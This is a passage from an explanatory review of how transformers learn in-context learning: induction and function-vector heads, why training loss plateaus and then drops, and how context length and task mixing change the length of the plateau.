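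Singh and colleagues also found that the full network grows several induction heads, although one is enough. The strongest head alone reached 98% accuracy, and so did the others together without it. A network trained with a single second-layer head still learned the task, but the jump came later, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning. They also make removal tests harder to interpret, because a head can look unimportant only because other heads do the same job.

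### When the answer is not in the prompt

Copying can solve all of these tasks, but few-shot prompts often require something else. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the answer is "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt. The model has to infer that the task is to name capitals, then recall Egypt's from its weights.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, built a small version of this problem. There were 64 classes of item and three tasks, each with its own fixed assignment of labels to classes. A prompt gave four labelled examples from one task and then a query, which usually belonged to none of the classes in the examples. A two-layer network with one head per layer improved in three jumps, each with a different circuit:

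| Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|
| 30–40% | Only the query. It has stored the possible answers and in effect guesses the task. |
| About 75% | The query and the labels in the prompt, without linking labels to items |
| 100% | The query and the complete item–label pairs |

The middle stage works by elimination. Suppose there are two tasks, and the query's label is red in one and blue in the other. If every class has its own label and red already belongs to another item in the prompt, the answer must be blue. With $K$ classes and four examples, the label that gives the answer away appears with probability $4/(K-1)$. The network guesses in the remaining cases, so its accuracy should be

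$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

The prediction is 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32, and networks restricted to this circuit came very close to it. The circuit doesn't depend on which item each label belongs to, so it keeps working when the labels in the prompt are shuffled. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that something similar explains why large language models often do well on prompts with random labels.

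The final circuit starts much like an induction circuit, with the first layer combining each item with its label. The second layer uses these pairs to identify the task, instead of finding one match and copying it. So the account of Reddy and of Singh and colleagues covers one kind of in-context learning, and a task that needs inference can have several plateaus. With one task instead of three, the network again learned in a single jump.

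When each layer had two heads, the jumps in accuracy also largely disappeared. One head learned the circuit that uses only the query, and the other learned something close to the final circuit. The attention patterns still changed abruptly. A large model has many heads, so its circuits could also change suddenly even if its accuracy rises smoothly. In GPT-2 XL, Minegishi and colleagues found that labels attend to their examples mostly in early layers and the query attends to labels mostly in later ones, as in the small network. But GPT-2 XL was already trained, so this doesn't show whether its circuits formed in the same order.

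### Do induction heads carry few-shot learning in trained models?

The main alternatives to induction heads are function-vector heads, whose outputs together encode which task the prompt demonstrates. To find them, researchers average a head's output over correct prompts for a task, such as naming capitals. They then insert that average into prompts with shuffled answers and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified such heads in the language model GPT-J. Some, but not all, also passed the usual test for induction heads.

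In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They removed heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten in-context examples each. Removing function-vector heads did much more harm, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also did some harm, mostly because some of them scored well on the tests for both kinds. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads but keeping the top function-vector heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

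Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, gave a different ranking. In most of the larger models, it depended more on induction heads, which largely reconciles the two studies. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found the same split in three more models, though the two with unusual architectures relied more on induction heads than the standard one did.

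Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads still matter because they help the model to learn the more complex function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared.

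Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing most of the incentive to copy. They trained a model with a billion weights on ordinary text, but left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7% of the total. At step 5,000, this model repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for a model trained normally. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random barely changed accuracy (93.5%), so the drop wasn't simply due to less training signal.

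The model never had the sudden jump, but it learned to answer few-shot questions at about the same time as the ordinary model. On 34 tasks that require more than copying, with prompts that didn't contain the answer, its final average accuracy was 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary model. Function-vector heads still formed. When Şahin and colleagues measured the loss difference only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, even the ordinary model showed no sudden jump.

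This is the best evidence so far that the jump in language models is mainly a jump in copying, and that other kinds of few-shot learning don't depend on it. It doesn't show that those other kinds can develop without any induction heads, because one head in the altered model still scored above 80% on the attention part of the induction test, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model. Accuracy was also low on many tasks (about 6% on translation), so more demanding kinds of in-context learning might behave differently.

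Models also seem to form fewer induction heads when they can copy in some other way. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models with 1.7 billion weights a built-in copying component. These models formed four induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied better.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, November 2026) traced how three models with 3 to 4 billion weights label sentences from examples. In a typical prompt, complaints are followed by "bar" and compliments by "foo", and the model has to label a new sentence. About 20 heads in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B write the class of each sentence into the label that follows it. About 90 later heads then attend to labels whose recorded class matches the new sentence, and copy them. This is the induction circuit's method with a more abstract match, much as Olsson and colleagues had conjectured for large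 models. Twenty of the later heads carried about 60% of the effect of switching the classes in Qwen3-4B, and 20 carried about half in Llama-3.2-3B.

The standard test for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, doesn't reliably find the label-reading heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the 16 heads that scored highest on the test were suppressing the label-reading heads, and removing those 16 made the correct label more likely. This may partly explain why removing "induction heads" often does little harm to few-shot accuracy. The test selects heads that copy literally, and these can differ from the heads that match by meaning.

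Gao and Gao also found that, across checkpoints of OLMo-2, the ability to copy a repeated label appeared first and the ability to select labels by class appeared last. The version with a billion weights never developed the heads for selecting by class, and it never learned the task. This order would be expected if learning to copy helps a model learn more abstract matching. But Şahin and colleagues trained a model that learned some few-shot tasks with very little copying, so the order alone doesn't show that one ability depends on the other.

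## What does the mathematics say about the length of the plateau?

A copying circuit forms late because each of its parts does little until the others work. This idea can be used in mathematical models of training to predict how long the plateau lasts. In some models, the plateau is long because the weights start very small. In others, its length depends on the data and the prompt length, and training leaves the plateau even if the relevant weights start at zero.

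### A product of two weights

Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the correct output is 1. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$$

If training takes very small steps, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1 - ab)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = (1 - ab)\,a$$

where the training time $t$ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Each weight's speed is proportional to the other weight, so when both are small, both learn slowly. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product $u = ab$ follows

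$$\frac{du}{dt} = a\,\frac{db}{dt} + b\,\frac{da}{dt} = (a^2 + b^2)(1 - u) = 2u(1 - u)$$

Starting from $u_0$, the product reaches 0.5 at time

$$t_{1/2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1 - u_0}{u_0}$$

This gives times of about 4.6 for $u_0 = 10^{-4}$ and 9.2 for $u_0 = 10^{-8}$. With a learning rate of 0.01, these are about 460 and 920 steps, so making the starting product 10,000 times smaller only doubles the wait here.

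Starting from $10^{-4}$, $u$ at first doubles about every 0.35 units of time. By time 2.3 it has grown a hundredfold to 0.01, but the loss has fallen only from 0.50 to 0.49. Over the next 2.3 units $u$ rises to 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.13. After another 2.3 units the loss is almost zero. A graph of the loss shows a plateau and then a drop, but $u$ grows gradually throughout, and a graph of its logarithm is close to a straight line for the whole plateau. The rise from 0.1 to 0.9 takes 2.2 units for any starting value below 0.1, so a smaller start makes the plateau longer without making the drop slower.

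At $a = b = 0$ both rates are zero, so a network that starts exactly there never learns. This is a saddle point, because the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.49 if both weights move to 0.1, but rises to 0.51 if one moves to 0.1 and the other to −0.1. Real networks usually start with small random weights, which can put them close to such a point, and the plateau is the time they need to get away from it. The single-weight loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - a)^2$ has no saddle point. Starting near zero, the weight gets halfway to its target in 0.7 units of time, with no plateau.

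### Why some models have one drop and others a staircase

The same equation appears in an attention layer that learns linear regression from examples. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, studied a one-layer model without a softmax. This simplification let them work out most of the training process by hand. The model sees $N$ examples of a linear function and summarises them as

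$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

For example, if the hidden multiplier is 3 and the prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (−1, −3), then $r = 3$. Multiplying $r$ by the query 5 gives the right answer, 15. In general, the prediction for a single input is

$$\hat{y} = v \cdot U \cdot r \cdot x_{\text{query}}$$

where $U$ is the key–query weight, which controls how strongly the query attends to the examples, and $v$ is the value weight, which scales what the head passes on. If either weight is zero, the model answers 0 every time, which is the no-context solution for this task.

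Theorists often merge the key and query matrices into one, as in this formula. Zhang and colleagues showed that the merged model has only two kinds of stationary point: the saddle at zero and the finished solution. From a small start, the loss therefore has one plateau and one drop. The time to leave the plateau is about

$$\frac{\tau}{\lVert \Lambda^2 \rVert}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_{\text{init}}}$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $w_{\text{init}}$ is the initial size of a layer's weights, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the unit of time. For uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, the researchers also found a formula for the whole curve. With one input and a very long prompt, this formula reduces to the two-weight solution above, with $u_0 = w_{\text{init}}^2$. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives a similar logarithmic dependence on the starting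 weights for the delay in a model of grokking, so the logarithm is not specific to in-context learning.

Ordinary transformers keep the key and query weights separate, so a head has three factors to learn instead of two. With three equal weights and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, each weight grows at the rate $a^2(1 - a^3)$. While the weights are small this is about $a^2$, and the wait is roughly $1/a_0$, where $a_0$ is the starting value. The number of factors then matters a great deal:

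| Each weight starts at | Time for one weight to reach 0.5 | Time for a product of two | Time for a product of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.7 | 9.2 | about 10,000 |

This fits the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, in which the plateau largely disappeared when the network had to learn only one of the circuit's three parts.

With separate keys and queries, the model also has many more stationary points, where training can stall. If there are $D$ inputs, there are $2^D$ such points, one for each subset of the $D$ principal components (the independent directions in which the inputs vary) that the model can learn. When the initial weights are small, training passes close to only $D + 1$ of them. The model learns the directions one at a time, in order of decreasing variance. Each new direction produces a drop in the loss, with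 a plateau before it.

A simple example is a function of two inputs with hidden coefficients (3, 5), where the first input varies more than the second. The correct answer to the query (2, 1) is 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11. With long prompts, the model answers 0 on the first plateau. On the second plateau it answers about 6, because it has learned to use the first input but not the second. It is already learning from the prompt at this stage, and does well on any query where the second input is close to zero. After the second drop it answers about 11.

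Zhang and colleagues tested this with inputs whose variances along their four principal components were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For prompts with 31 examples, their formula predicts four plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21, and a final loss of 0.14. The simulated curves closely matched these values. The later plateaus lasted longer, because the time to learn a direction with variance $\lambda$ is proportional to $1/\lambda^2$. The variance is squared because it enters once through the examples and once through the query. From the same small initialisation, a direction with a quarter of the variance therefore takes 16 times as long to learn.

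The number of plateaus also depends on the size of the heads, so two models that can represent exactly the same functions can have very different loss curves. In the simplest model, each head has one key vector and one query vector and can learn one direction. If a head has several key–query pairs, they all share one value weight. Once that weight has grown for the first pair, the other pairs learn much faster. In experiments with eight inputs, the loss curve had eight clear plateaus with one pair per head, four with two pairs and two with four pairs.

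Zhang and colleagues repeated the main experiments with softmax attention. The loss still dropped once in the merged version and several times in the separate version with one key–query pair per head, although between those drops it fell slowly rather than staying completely flat. Larger starting weights shortened the plateaus, and the largest removed them, so that the loss fell fastest at the beginning. Practical models often have starting weights between these extremes, and the researchers suggest that the loss curves of real models mix the two shapes.

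The staircase also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) extends the equations of Zhang and colleagues to spectral gradient descent, which makes a weight matrix's update equally large in every direction. In that theory, all the heads learn at the same time. So the staircase comes partly from ordinary gradient descent, which makes larger updates in the directions with the strongest signal, and not only from the task or the architecture.

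### Why training pauses at shorter histories

Linear regression has no word order, so these results don't directly explain the plateaus on Markov chains, where a model first counts single tokens and then pairs. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, analysed a broader version of that task. In an $n$-gram model, the next token depends on the previous $n - 1$ tokens, and every sequence comes from a new set of probabilities. In a 4-gram task, a model must therefore find where the last three tokens occurred together earlier in the sequence and count what came next.

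When Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on the 4-gram task, the test loss fell in steps. It plateaued near the losses of models that use no history, one previous token and two previous tokens, and ended near the loss of the full solution, which uses three. They then proved that, in a simplified two-layer transformer, the weights that implement these shorter-history models are nearly stationary points, where the gradient is close to zero.

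The proof starts from the formula for the gradient. For a weight $\theta$, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \left(p_\theta(s) - p(s)\right)\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta}\right]$$

where $p_\theta(s)$ is the probability the model gives to the next token $s$, and $p(s)$ is the true probability. The first factor is the model's error. The second describes how a small change in the weight would alter the prediction.

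Suppose the current token is B, and the token before it is equally likely to be A or C. The next token is A with probability 0.9 after A B and 0.1 after C B. A model that looks only at B predicts 0.5, so its errors are −0.4 and +0.4. If a small change in a weight affects the prediction in the same way in both cases, the two errors cancel and the gradient for that weight is zero. The prediction is off by 0.4 in both cases, but the model can't improve it without telling them apart.

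As in the two-weight problem, small changes in this larger network can't separate the cases because two things have to change at once. A first-layer head has to pass on the token from two places back, and the second layer has to start comparing that token with the current history. Neither change has any effect on its own, because the second layer either ignores the token or has no token to compare.

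Varre and colleagues saw this happen in a smaller experiment. They used five possible tokens, sequences of length 32 and a task where the next token depended on the previous two. The two first-layer heads began by spreading their attention evenly. Then both attended to the previous token, and the loss stayed on a plateau. Eventually one head shifted its attention to the token before that, and the loss dropped to its final level.

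The theorem doesn't determine the order of the steps. With the data used here, the token two places back is as informative as the previous one, and solutions that match only that token can also be stationary under some further assumptions. As in the regression model, training probably visits only some of the stationary solutions.

The result also doesn't give the length of the plateaus. It describes the shape of the loss around certain points, in the limit of infinitely long sequences and infinitely sharp attention. Varre and colleagues suggest that curvature in the loss or random noise in training eventually moves a model away from these points, but they don't calculate how long this takes. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) does follow the movement from one saddle point to the next, in a task where some past positions matter more than others. It treats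 several softmax heads together because they influence one another, which models that separate the heads can miss.

### A slight slope instead of a saddle

Gibson and colleagues worked out how long the plateau should last for the step from single tokens to pairs. In their reduced transformer, $\delta$ measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous token, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the second layer favours positions where the first layer has recorded the current token. When both are zero, the model spreads its attention evenly.

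A rough calculation makes the starting point look like a saddle. If we replace every count in the sequence with its long-run average, $\beta$ and $\delta$ affect the loss only through their product $\beta\delta$, much like $a$ and $b$ above. But then making both parameters negative would help as much as making both positive. Two negative parameters would not form an induction head, because the first layer would attend less to the previous token. The calculation therefore can't explain why training reliably forms an induction head.

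Gibson and colleagues therefore kept the small differences between actual counts and long-run averages. Near the plateau, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} - c_\beta\,\beta - c_\delta\,\delta$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}}$ is the loss from counting single tokens, and $c_\beta$ and $c_\delta$ are small positive numbers. The plateau has a slight slope, and both parameters can start growing without any help from the other.

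The slope for $\delta$ comes from the slight tendency of tokens to return after two steps. With 10 possible tokens and the chains used here, the average chance of this is 10.8% instead of 10%, because some tokens happen to follow themselves often. The token just before the current one is therefore a weak clue to the next one, so giving it a little more attention improves the prediction. This effect works through a direct path from the first layer to the output, which the finished circuit doesn't use, and has nothing to do with copying pairs.

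The slope for $\beta$ arises because, before the previous-token head has formed, the first layer records at each position the average of all the tokens so far, and this average acts as a very weak previous-token head. Suppose the current token is A, and B often follows A. At an earlier B, the average contains slightly more A than usual, since an A probably came just before. If the second layer attends to positions whose average contains a lot of A, it will attend to B slightly more often than chance, and B is a good guess for the next token.

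At position $i$, one extra A changes the average by about $1/i$. Adding up these contributions over the sequence gives

$$H_N = 1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N} \approx \ln N + 0.58$$

which is about 6.1 for 256 tokens and 7.5 for 1,024. The growth equations are

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{I\,H_N}{3N}, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{F_1}{3N}$$

Here $F_1$, about 0.08, is the two-step excess summed over the 10 tokens. $I$ is positive and measures how much the current token reveals about the next. The 3 appears because the reduced model averages three paths to the output during the plateau. A fourth path, which repeats the current token, gives bad predictions on average, and training removes it almost at once.

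Both rates stay constant until the parameters reach values of around 1, when the exponentials in the softmax take over. At position 100, for instance, the share of attention on the previous token is

$$\frac{e^\delta}{e^\delta + 99}$$

This is 1% when $\delta = 0$ and 3% when $\delta = 1$, but 60% when $\delta = 5$. As the attention sharpens, each parameter also makes the other more useful. Gibson and colleagues describe the loss at this stage as a sharp cliff.

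On this account, small starting weights do not explain the length of the plateau, since both parameters start at exactly zero in the reduced model. The theory is still compatible with the near-stationary points of Varre and colleagues, whose theorem describes the limit of infinite sequence length. The slopes shrink as the sequence gets longer and vanish in that limit, though the two papers consider slightly different settings of the weights. For sequences of realistic length, the slopes are small but large enough to end the plateau, and their size determines when it ends.

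### Removing one of the slopes

The best test of the theory is the experiment in which Gibson and colleagues randomly redrew the second-to-last token of each sequence. This sets $F_1$ to zero without disturbing the longer-range statistics behind the slope for $\beta$. To see what should happen, the equation for $\delta$ needs one more term, which describes the help it gets from $\beta$:

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx k\beta + \frac{F_1}{3N}, \qquad k = \frac{I \ln N}{3N}$$

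With ordinary data, the last term dominates at first and $\delta$ grows in proportion to $t$. If $F_1 = 0$, then $\delta$ can grow only through $\beta$. Since $\beta \approx kt$, the equation becomes $d\delta/dt \approx k^2 t$, which gives

$$\delta \approx \tfrac{1}{2}k^2t^2$$

This is the quadratic growth the researchers observed, while $\beta$ still grew linearly, as predicted. With the redrawn token, $\delta$ also fluctuated until $\beta$ was large enough to push it steadily upwards.

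This is stronger evidence than a good fit to a loss curve, because many theories could produce such a fit. The researchers changed one statistic of the data, and the growth of one parameter changed as they had calculated. The result also shows that the slope for $\beta$ can start the process alone, so the direct slope for $\delta$ isn't essential.

### How the wait grows with the length of the context

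The theory also predicts how the plateau depends on the sequence length $N$. Since $\beta$ grows faster than $\delta$, it largely sets the time of the drop. Its rate is proportional to $H_N/N$, so the wait should be proportional to $N/H_N$, or roughly $N/\ln N$. Going from 256 to 1,024 tokens makes $N$ four times as large and $\ln N$ 1.25 times as large, so the wait should be

$$\frac{1024/\ln 1024}{256/\ln 256} = \frac{4}{1.25} = 3.2$$

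times as long.

This formula applies when the model predicts only the token after the complete sequence. In ordinary (autoregressive) language-model training, the model predicts every token, so it also trains on short contexts, where the slope is steeper. Averaging $H_n/n$ over all context lengths up to $N$ gives about $(\ln N)^2/(2N)$, so the predicted wait becomes about $2N/(\ln N)^2$. The same change in length then makes the wait 2.6 times as long.

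For sequences of labelled items, *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* reports a much steeper law. A prompt has $N$ items, each followed by its label, and the model has to give the label of one of them when it appears again. With all weights starting at zero, the three parameters of the circuit form in a fixed order:

1. The output weights form first, in a time proportional to $N$. Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the prompt, which includes the correct label with a weight of about $1/N$. This is enough to give the output layer something to learn.
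2. Matching comes second, in a time proportional to $N^2$. The second layer gives the correct label only about $1/N$ of its attention, and the first layer's record of the item that came before the label is also diluted by about $1/N$, so the gradient is proportional to $1/N^2$.
3. Attention from each label to the item before it comes last. Its gradient becomes strong once the other two parts work, so it forms soon after matching does, and the total time is also proportional to $N^2$.

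The proof assumes that only these three parameters can change, that all items and labels are at right angles to one another, and that the query always repeats the last item in the list. The measured training times approached the predicted quadratic curve.

| Task | Predicted wait | Wait at $N = 1{,}024$ compared with $N = 256$ |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chains, predicting only the last token (Gibson and colleagues) | $N/\ln N$ | 3.2 times as long |
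| Markov chains, predicting every token (Gibson and colleagues) | $2N/(\ln N)^2$ | 2.6 times as long |
| Labelled items (*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*) | $N^2$ | 16 times as long |

The two theories describe similar circuits, so the difference between their predictions probably comes from the number of useful matches. In a Markov chain with 10 possible tokens, the current token has appeared many times before, and each earlier occurrence adds a little to the gradient. In the list of labelled items, there is only one match, and a longer list dilutes it. If that is right, no single formula will describe how context length affects the formation of induction heads. In ordinary text, where some words recur often and others only once, the effect could lie anywhere between the two predictions.

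Baherwani and colleagues found that context length was also the main influence on the plateau in their task, where a model must work out a hidden rule from rows of coloured cells. They varied the number of possible rules, the number of colours, how many neighbouring cells each cell depends on, and how many times the rule applies between rows. These changes usually did not affect how long the loss took to start falling, unless they made the task too hard to learn in 10,000 steps. A longer context generally lengthened the plateau, but adding rows to a very short prompt at first shortened it, because the extra rows gave the model more evidence about the rule.

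### Which models the transition-time theory covers

Gibson and colleagues derived their formula for plain gradient descent on an endless supply of different Markov chains. With fewer than about 94 chains, their full model memorised them instead of forming an induction head. The derivation also requires all tokens to be statistically alike, which lets single numbers replace whole matrices. The model must also represent position by relative bias, which adds a learned number to each attention score according to the distance between the two tokens. One parameter, $\delta$, can therefore describe all of the attention to the previous token.

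The researchers then relaxed some of these restrictions. The $N/\ln N$ law also held in a two-layer transformer without the first feedforward layer, trained by gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The law for predicting every token held in a network with relative position bias, learned embeddings, ordinary query, key and value matrices, and a feedforward output, again trained by gradient descent.

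The theory did not fully carry over to more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings. The comparisons included AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, and rotary encoding, which represents position by rotating the query and key vectors. Both are common in large language models. AdamW takes relatively large steps for weights whose gradients have been small, so small gradients needn't mean slow progress. With rotary encoding, attention to the previous token depends on the query and key weights as well as on distance, and no single parameter controls it. The theory gives a tested explanation of why the plateau ends in small models, but its formulas can't yet predict how many training steps a large language model needs to form induction heads.

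## Which training data shorten or lengthen the plateau?

Longer contexts lengthen the plateau. Small models leave it much sooner if they train on several families of task at once, and they also leave it sooner if some tokens or examples keep recurring. It is odd that both help, because mixing tasks makes the data more varied while repetition makes it less varied.

### Training on several families at once

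Kim and colleagues found that six kinds of problem take less time to learn together than one does alone. They trained a 12-layer transformer on six families of function with 10 inputs, separately and in every combination. Four are regression families: linear functions, quadratic functions, sparse linear functions (only three inputs matter) and LeakyReLU functions (linear, but with negative outputs halved). In the other two, the answer is the parity of two or three hidden positions.

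The researchers divided each family's loss by the loss of its no-context solution, so every plateau has a height of about 1. They counted a plateau as over when the average loss over 100 steps fell below 0.8. The table gives the average number of steps this took, over all combinations that include the family:

| Families trained together | Linear | Sparse linear | Quadratic | LeakyReLU | Parity of two | Parity of three |
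|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 33,800 | 17,100 | 9,700 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 17,500 | 9,900 | 3,700 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,300 | 5,100 | 2,300 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 4 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 2,600 | 4,700 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 2,600 | 3,200 | 4,800 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 1,900 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

The batch size stayed at 64 prompts, so with six families each one got about 11 prompts per step. A model trained on linear regression alone needed about 2.3 million prompts to leave the plateau, while a model trained on the full mixture needed only about 20,000 linear prompts. The mixture model finished learning all six families in about 5,000 steps, compared with 41,100 for linear regression alone.

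The exact size of the speed-up is uncertain because the time for a single family varies a lot. Linear regression alone took 35,600 steps on average in the main experiment, but 19,000 in a run used for a later test. In another experiment, it took only 2,800 steps alone and 2,000 in a mixture where one family made up half of each batch and four others an eighth each. The parity results are more convincing because, when trained alone, neither parity family left its plateau within a million steps.

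Mixing also shortened the plateau in Mamba and Hyena, two kinds of sequence model without attention heads, so the benefit can't depend on anything peculiar to attention. The researchers tested three pairs of families in each model, such as parity of two with linear regression.

The same effect appeared in a task with real words. The prompt shows five groups of four words, each followed by the word from one particular position (always the third, for example), and the model has to pick the right word from a sixth group. A model trained only on this task stayed on the plateau for over 180,000 steps. When half of the training came from a version with two words per group, the model left the plateau after 3,200 steps.

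Mixing task families doesn't always shorten the plateau for every family. When Kim and colleagues combined quadratic regression with RegBench, a task in which a random automaton (a simple machine that moves between states) generates the strings, the plateau shortened for quadratic regression but not for RegBench. They describe the benefit of mixing as a general tendency.

### What the families have in common

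Kim and colleagues propose that every task has a part shared by all the families and a part specific to it. On this view, the shared part is what takes so long to learn, and mixing families helps because the model sees that part in several settings.

To test this, they trained a model on one family, saved it as it left the plateau and then trained it on another family. The second plateau was shorter than for a model starting from scratch. The time to finish learning the second family also fell, though less consistently. Similarly, in the word tasks, a model that had just learned to choose between two words learned the four-word version sooner.

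An induction head is an obvious candidate for the common part. Kim and colleagues tested this by training models on a retrieval task that an induction head solves exactly. Each prompt lists keys with their values, then repeats one key, and the model has to give its value. Every key had four possible values, and the value changed between prompts, so the model couldn't memorise the answer. Models saved from this task had no significant head start on regression or parity. The common part must therefore be more than an induction head, and it is unclear whether an induction head helps with these tasks at all. The researchers leave open what the common part is.

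Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, show in a simple case how a common part could produce the speed-up. They use one layer of linear attention, and all the tasks are linear functions $f(x) = w \cdot x$. In the mixture, $w$ comes from one of two groups, each of which uses $r$ directions, and some directions belong to both. In the comparison, $w$ comes from a single group that covers all $q$ directions evenly. The total variance of $w$ is 1 in both cases, so the variance along each direction is:

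| | Single group | Mixture, shared direction | Mixture, other direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In general | $1/q$ | $1/r$ | $1/(2r)$ |
| With $q = 12$ and $r = 8$ | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

In this example, the groups share four directions. Mixing gives each shared direction 1.5 times as much variance and reduces the variance of the other eight. The model still learns faster overall. It spends most of the time learning the shared directions, then learns the rest quickly. A likely reason is that all the directions share one value weight, as in the multi-pair heads of Zhang and colleagues.

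So Kim and colleagues' explanation is correct in at least one model. But we can't use this model to identify what linear regression shares with parity, because its shared directions are directions of the coefficients $w$, and a parity function has no such coefficients.

Kim and colleagues also tested a small network that does no in-context learning. It had to learn 15 outputs computed from the same 10 hidden features. The plateau was much shorter when the outputs combined the features in clearly different ways than when the combinations were similar. The benefit of mixing may therefore apply to learning shared features in general.

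### When the model can't read its inputs

In *Breaking through the Learning Plateaus of In-context Learning in Transformer*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2024) proposed instead that the model makes slow progress because it hasn't learned to represent the individual inputs well.

Their main task uses images from Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated images of simple objects that vary in six factors, including the object's colour, shape and size. Each prompt consists of labelled images followed by a new one. The labels depend on only one of the six factors, and the model isn't told which. For example, a green cube gets label 1 if the labels depend on colour and green objects have label 1, but it gets label 3 if they depend on shape and cubes have label 3.

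The model needs two kinds of information to answer. Fu and colleagues call them components, although they don't correspond to separate parts of the network:

- The weights component is what the model can tell about an image from its weights alone, such as that it shows a green cube. To measure it, the researchers removed the in-context examples and trained a simple classifier to read all six factors from the model's internal vectors.
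- The context component is what the model has learned from the examples, mainly which factor determines the labels. A second classifier tried to read that factor from the internal vectors, with 39 examples in the prompt.

When every prompt used the same assignment of labels to values, both scores rose during training. When the assignment changed at random between prompts, the context score rose along with accuracy, but the weights score fell below its level in the untrained model, which means training had made the model worse at representing the images. Increasing the number of possible assignments lengthened the plateau and lowered the weights score.

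Fu and colleagues suggest that representing an image well does little for the model until it can identify which factor determines the label. Recognising the object as a green cube doesn't help much if the label could depend on its size or the colour of the floor.

The correlation between low scores and long plateaus is weak evidence, because the researchers measured the scores after 50 epochs. By then, a model that had left its plateau early had had more time to improve its representations. The better evidence comes from three attempts to strengthen the weights component directly:

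| Remedy | What changes in training | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | A few epochs with one fixed assignment of labels, then random assignments | The first plateau disappears and a later one gets shorter |
| Mixed training | Half the prompts use the fixed assignment and half use random ones | No pronounced plateau |
| Extra loss | The model must also predict all six factors of each image | Much faster learning |

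In all three cases, the researchers tested the model on random assignments. After 20 epochs of mixed training, a model with 6.69 million weights was about as accurate as one with 13.88 million weights after 50 epochs of ordinary training. In a control for the extra loss, the model had to predict which factor determined the labels instead of the factors of each image, and this gave only a marginal benefit.

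The remedies had mixed results on language tasks. An extra loss for the words at each position shortened the plateau on the word-selection task. Another task required the model to learn which label stood for which sentiment in film reviews. On this task, mixed training did worse than ordinary training for the first 30 epochs and better after about 35. Fu and colleagues attribute the delay to reviews being harder to represent than images.

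### Which part is missing?

The two explanations make different predictions for linear regression with 10 inputs. The model receives the inputs as plain numbers, so it has little to learn about representing them. Fu and colleagues tested a similar task, in which the answer is the sign of $w \cdot x$. The weights component was impaired only with more than 30 inputs, and below that the extra loss had little effect. But Kim and colleagues saw plateaus of tens of thousands of steps with only 10 inputs, so poor representation of the inputs can't be the main cause of those plateaus.

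Kim and colleagues' explanation does not easily account for the Shapes3D results. If the plateau came only from the difficulty of learning a common procedure for using examples, it is unclear why training the model to recognise shapes and colours should shorten it so much. Their explanation is also vague until someone identifies the common part. Researchers can use it to explain the RegBench result afterwards, by supposing that the automaton task has little in common with the other tasks, but they couldn't have used it to predict that result.

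Some results fit both explanations. Mixed training on Shapes3D is also a kind of task mixing, since prompts with a fixed assignment are an easier version of the same problem. In the word task, adding the two-word version trains the model both to use examples and to represent words and their positions.

The part a model is missing during the plateau most likely differs between tasks. The model needs both usable representations of the inputs and a way to compare the examples, and neither is much use without the other, so the plateau would last until the model has learned both. This agrees with the account of the induction circuit, where the timing of the jump also depends on which part is hardest to learn from the data.

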